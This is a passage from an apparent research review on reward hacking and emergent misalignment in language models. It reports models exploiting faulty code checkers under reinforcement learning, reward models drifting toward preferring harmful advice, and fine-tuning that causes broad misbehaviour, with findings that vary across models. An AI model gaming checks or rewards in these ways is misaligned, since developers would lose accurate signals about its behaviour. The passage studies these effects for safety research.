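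In another set of experiments, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models (including GPT-OSS-120b) reliably learned to cheat when the prompt described the exploits, but misalignment appeared in only some runs. Inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in these experiments, and Jose and Stastny acknowledge that this conflicts with their own result.

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn to exploit faulty code checkers under reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to. The team then fine-tuned larger models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. Without being asked to cheat, GPT-OSS-20b used the new exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in under 5%. When asked, both used them in about 35% of cases, so the two models differed more in their tendency to cheat than in their ability to.

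The experiments closest to harmless text used an LLM judge to supply the reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that rewarding inaccurate answers made reasoning models increasingly misaligned, especially those without safety training. Its explanation is that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning, because the policy learns from its own outputs. However, inaccurate answers can do harm, unlike most fragments about the sea.

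*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes a closer case, in which Jørgenvåg and colleagues caused misalignment in open models by using GRPO with plausibly harmless rewards. After a short warm-up, the effect was stronger than fine-tuning on the same number of examples produced. This weakens the argument that reinforcement learning is safer because it teaches less per example. But a language model that grades answers can reward attitudes and tone, which a syllable count can't do.

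Puri and Prakash found that teaching a reward model a surface preference can have side effects. They trained one on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers to prefer the politer answer. When they tested it on pairs of sound and harmful advice in eight fields, it preferred the harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs, up from none. This may be because the politer answers, like the harmful ones, tended to be less specific and more reassuring. On open-ended questions unrelated to advice, the model's preference for harmful answers stayed near zero.

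The preference for politeness had come to include something that nobody meant to teach. A policy trained on a readability formula can change in this way too, even though the formula itself can't. Learning to write short sentences might, for example, also make the policy's tone blunter or its warnings fewer, and a developer who tested only for readability would miss these changes.

### How far the results carry over to other models

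Taylor and colleagues found the unrelated misbehaviour in GPT-4.1, but the effect varies widely between models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the original insecure-code result in GPT-4o but found it "far from universal" among 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured shifts in eight kinds of misbehaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model always misbehaves). The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models shifted least, though the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture. Model size had no clear relationship to the size of the shift.

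*School of Reward Hacks* was too small for this comparison, which required at least 4,000 training examples per dataset. The dataset's effect on newer models is therefore still unknown, even for imitation.

A direct test on text metrics would take fairly little new work, because Yoon and colleagues have already trained the same models both with constraint checkers alone, which produced hollow answers, and with their CALIF method, which didn't. Researchers could run a set of misalignment tests on both versions and the original. If only the version with hollow answers scored differently from the original, gaming would be the likely cause.

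A test of whether learning to game simple metrics changes a model elsewhere should cover many behaviours. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, yet they had become more discriminatory.
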